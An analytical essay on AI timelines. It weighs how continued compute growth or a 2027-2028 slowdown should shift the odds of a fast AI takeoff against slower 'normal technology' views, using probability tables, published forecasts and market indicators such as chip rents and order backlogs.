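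The slow view includes both people who expect AI to disappoint its customers and people who expect it to be very useful, like electricity, without ever setting off a takeoff. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts both electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Such technologies attract enormous investment, as the railways did. Suppose each group gets half of the 70 percent, and the probability of continued growth is 0.5 if AI is useful but ordinary and 0.1 if it disappoints.

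| View | Before | Probability of continued growth | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 30% | 0.6 | 46% |
| Useful but ordinary | 35% | 0.5 | 45% |
| Disappointing | 35% | 0.1 | 9% |

Continued growth would nearly rule out the case in which AI disappoints, but it would leave the other two about equally likely, as they were before, so someone who already thought AI was useful would learn very little about takeoff from two more years of full order books.

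Growth would be stronger evidence for the fast scenarios if it lasted longer. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, funding can't keep up the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Investors can fund growth in 2027 partly in the hope of later returns. But if companies were still more than doubling their compute every year in 2031, AI would have to be bringing in revenue on a scale that ordinary technologies rarely reach so quickly.

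### A slowdown that both sides expect

Several banks forecast much slower growth in AI spending in 2028, and Dean's supply forecast for *AI 2027* has new compute growing only about 1.7 times that year. A slowdown in 2028 would therefore do little to show which side is right, since both predicted it. A slowdown in 2027 would be more surprising under the fast scenarios, because suppliers plan to expand and most spending forecasts are high enough for another doubling.

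The example's probabilities of a slowdown, 0.4 on the fast view and 0.7 on the slow view, can be split by the year it starts. A slowdown that starts in 2027 might have a probability of 0.05 on the fast view and 0.20 on the slow view, and one that starts in 2028 might have 0.35 and 0.50. The earlier slowdown would lower the reader's probability for the fast view from 30 percent to 10, and the later one would lower it only to 23. Even 0.35 may be too low, because in the fast view's best-known supply forecast, new compute less than doubles in 2028. If a 2028 slowdown had a probability of 0.5 on both views, the reader's estimate would stay at 30 percent.

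How much we can learn from the cause of a slowdown also depends on when it happens. If a takeoff began in 2027, demand for chips would probably be extreme by 2028, and only a lack of supply could hold back deliveries. Weak demand in 2028 would therefore be strong evidence that no takeoff was under way, but a shortage of lithography machines that year would be compatible with almost any view.

What happens in 2027 will test the fast scenarios more directly than chip sales will. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that it would be hard to be highly confident by the end of the year whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. By November it thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027, and it gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Its simpler extrapolations mostly put the AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.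 If compute doubles on schedule and 2027 still ends without such a researcher, a chip shortage won't be the explanation, so the delay would count against the fast scenarios more than a slowdown in 2028 would.

### The same chance, spread over more years

Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that a slowdown would lower the chance of a takeoff in any given year. He wrote that training compute had grown more than fourfold a year, but that limits on chips, power and the share of the economy going to training would prevent this from continuing past 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where the easy ideas would also run out. He concluded that general AI would come either this decade or, quite possibly, much later.

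To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose each tenfold increase in compute has a 20 percent chance of reaching the threshold if no earlier increase has reached it.

| Compute growth per year | Chance per year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55 times | 12% | 71% |
| 1.56 times | 4% | 35% |
| 1.4 times | 3% | 28% |

The yearly chance of a takeoff falls by about two thirds or three quarters, but the chance for each tenfold increase stays the same. In this simple case, the lower yearly chance amounts to postponement. In practice, someone who has seen no takeoff by 2032 should expect to wait a good deal longer, and can't assume that it must be close because it is overdue.

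The argument is weaker if AI speeds up algorithmic progress. Patel thought in 2025 that AI would need until about 2032 to learn on the job as well as people do. In a reply to his essay, Kokotajlo gave a median of 2028 for the same ability. He argued that once AI could do most coding and then most research, an advance that had seemed likely to come in 2032 might arrive within the year. If he is right, the yearly chance could rise just before compute slows. Patel has since moved much closer to Kokotajlo, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he expects superintelligence by 2030. That date still fits the original argument, which put much of the probability in this decade.

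Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* gives a 50 percent chance of takeoff by 2032, before compute growth slows more sharply, and expects takeoff by 2060 at the latest unless a ban or other disruption intervenes. The probability therefore averages roughly 8 or 9 percentage points a year until 2032 and less than 2 points a year afterward. Nesov doesn't treat the slowdown as a refutation, since a takeoff could still begin on existing chips. One commenter thought a slowdown would count more heavily against the fast scenarios, claiming that over 90 percent of algorithmic progress comes from scaling up compute. Another found that claim partly convincing but weaker than it looks once checked against the data.

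### Two cases for a slower path

A slowdown would best fit the forecast in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), an issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, that AI would take about 20 years to automate all remote work. The estimate starts from the wages for jobs people can do remotely, which total about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. AI revenue should approach that level when AI can do all those jobs. Extrapolating Nvidia's revenue growth put that point seven or eight years away, but Erdil expected the growth rate to fall by about 30 percent with each doubling of revenue. The precedent was internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but grew only about a tenth as fast after the dot-com boom.

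Nvidia's revenue has since grown faster than Erdil's data suggested. In early 2025 its annualized revenue had been rising by about $20 billion a quarter. Over the year to October 2026 it rose by almost $60 billion a quarter, from about $228 billion to $463 billion. If it kept doubling every year, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032. With Erdil's falling growth rate, it would still take another 16 to 20 years. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether growth will slow, and two years of fast growth aren't enough to settle that. On Erdil's curve, yearly growth would drop to roughly 65 to 70 percent by the time revenue had doubled again, which is close to the growth some banks expect in cloud spending in 2027.

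Erdil also argued that more capable AI had not yet earned more per chip. Revenue per H100-equivalent was about $10,000 a year and had not grown since ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's figures fit that pattern so far. Its annualized revenue of about $20 billion at the end of 2025 came to roughly $12,000 for each of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If it reaches 7 million by the end of 2026, revenue of $50 billion would come to about $7,000 each. Part of that drop reflects cheaper chips, but there is no sign yet of the jump in value per chip that a takeoff should bring.

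Even so, Erdil now takes a fast takeoff more seriously. In April 2025, Erdil gave a 10 percent chance that algorithmic progress would accelerate tenfold for at least a few months on nearly fixed compute at some point in the following decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a software-only explosion within three years and a median of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent. Erdil traced the difference mainly to whether AI can greatly accelerate research with a fixed pool of chips. Progress during a slowdown might settle that question, though the slowdown by itself wouldn't.

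The other slower path doesn't require compute to slow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think it can change society only as fast as people and organizations adapt, which is slowly. New medicines, for example, need clinical trials that take years, however quickly AI finds the drugs. This view is compatible with another doubling of compute, and a fall in chip sales wouldn't confirm it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had come round to their thesis because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it.

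Evidence for the mechanism behind the fast scenarios would come from AI doing research whose answers can't easily be checked. Kapoor and his co-authors see a growing gap between such open-ended work and the tasks in most benchmarks. They plan to test AI on open-ended work regularly, and in their first trial expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. If reviewers began to accept such papers, the mechanism would become more plausible, whatever happened to chip sales.

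### Telling the causes apart

Chip rental prices help show whether a slowdown in deliveries comes from short supply or weak demand. If rents rise as deliveries slow, buyers want more chips than suppliers can make or connect. If rents fall quickly instead, buyers have lost interest or run out of money. Rents normally fall even in a healthy market, because newer chips do more for the same money. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the usual decline at about 30 percent a year, so only a much faster fall would suggest weak demand.

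Rising rents for AI chips could also be an early sign of a takeoff. Todd reasons that the price of compute should approach the value of the work AI does with it. In the spring of 2026, an H100 rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a remote employee, the rent might climb toward a typical American white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. If rents kept rising while chip deliveries also grew quickly, the rise would be hard to explain by a shortage alone.

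The size of the largest training run is much harder to interpret. On Epoch AI's podcast in 2025, Yafah Edelman expected growth in training compute to slow from about fivefold a year, even though labs could have sustained that rate. Runs had grown partly by lasting longer, and labs don't want to wait more than three to six months for a model. Without longer runs, training compute would grow 2.5 to 3 times a year. Labs also don't use all their chips for one run. Grok 3 trained on about 80,000 chips at a site that had between 100,000 and 200,000.

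| Measurement | Source and frequency | If supply is the limit | If customers don't pay enough | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip deliveries | Nvidia's accounts and Epoch AI's sales estimates, quarterly | Growth slows while suppliers stay sold out | Growth slows and suppliers have chips left over | Lulls between chip generations; higher prices that look like more chips; late accounts |
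| Rental prices | Cloud companies' price lists, which can change at any time | Rents hold steady or rise | Rents fall much faster than 30 percent a year | Long contracts hide changes for months; bankrupt owners may rent chips out cheaply |
| Order backlogs | Accounts and earnings calls of Oracle, CoreWeave, TSMC and ASML, mostly quarterly | Backlogs grow because suppliers can't deliver | Backlogs shrink or customers ask to renegotiate | A few labs that depend on investors account for many orders; inquiries aren't orders |
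| Stated reasons for cancellations | Company announcements, permit records and local news, irregular | Builders cite permits, grid connections or equipment, and move the project elsewhere | Builders cancel sites that already have power and permits | Companies would rather blame a permit than weak sales; many announced projects were never serious |
| Largest training run | Epoch AI's estimates and occasional disclosures by labs, irregular | Labs fill their sites and still want larger ones | Labs leave capacity unused or rent it out | Secrecy; delays of up to a year before release; labs may prefer many smaller runs |
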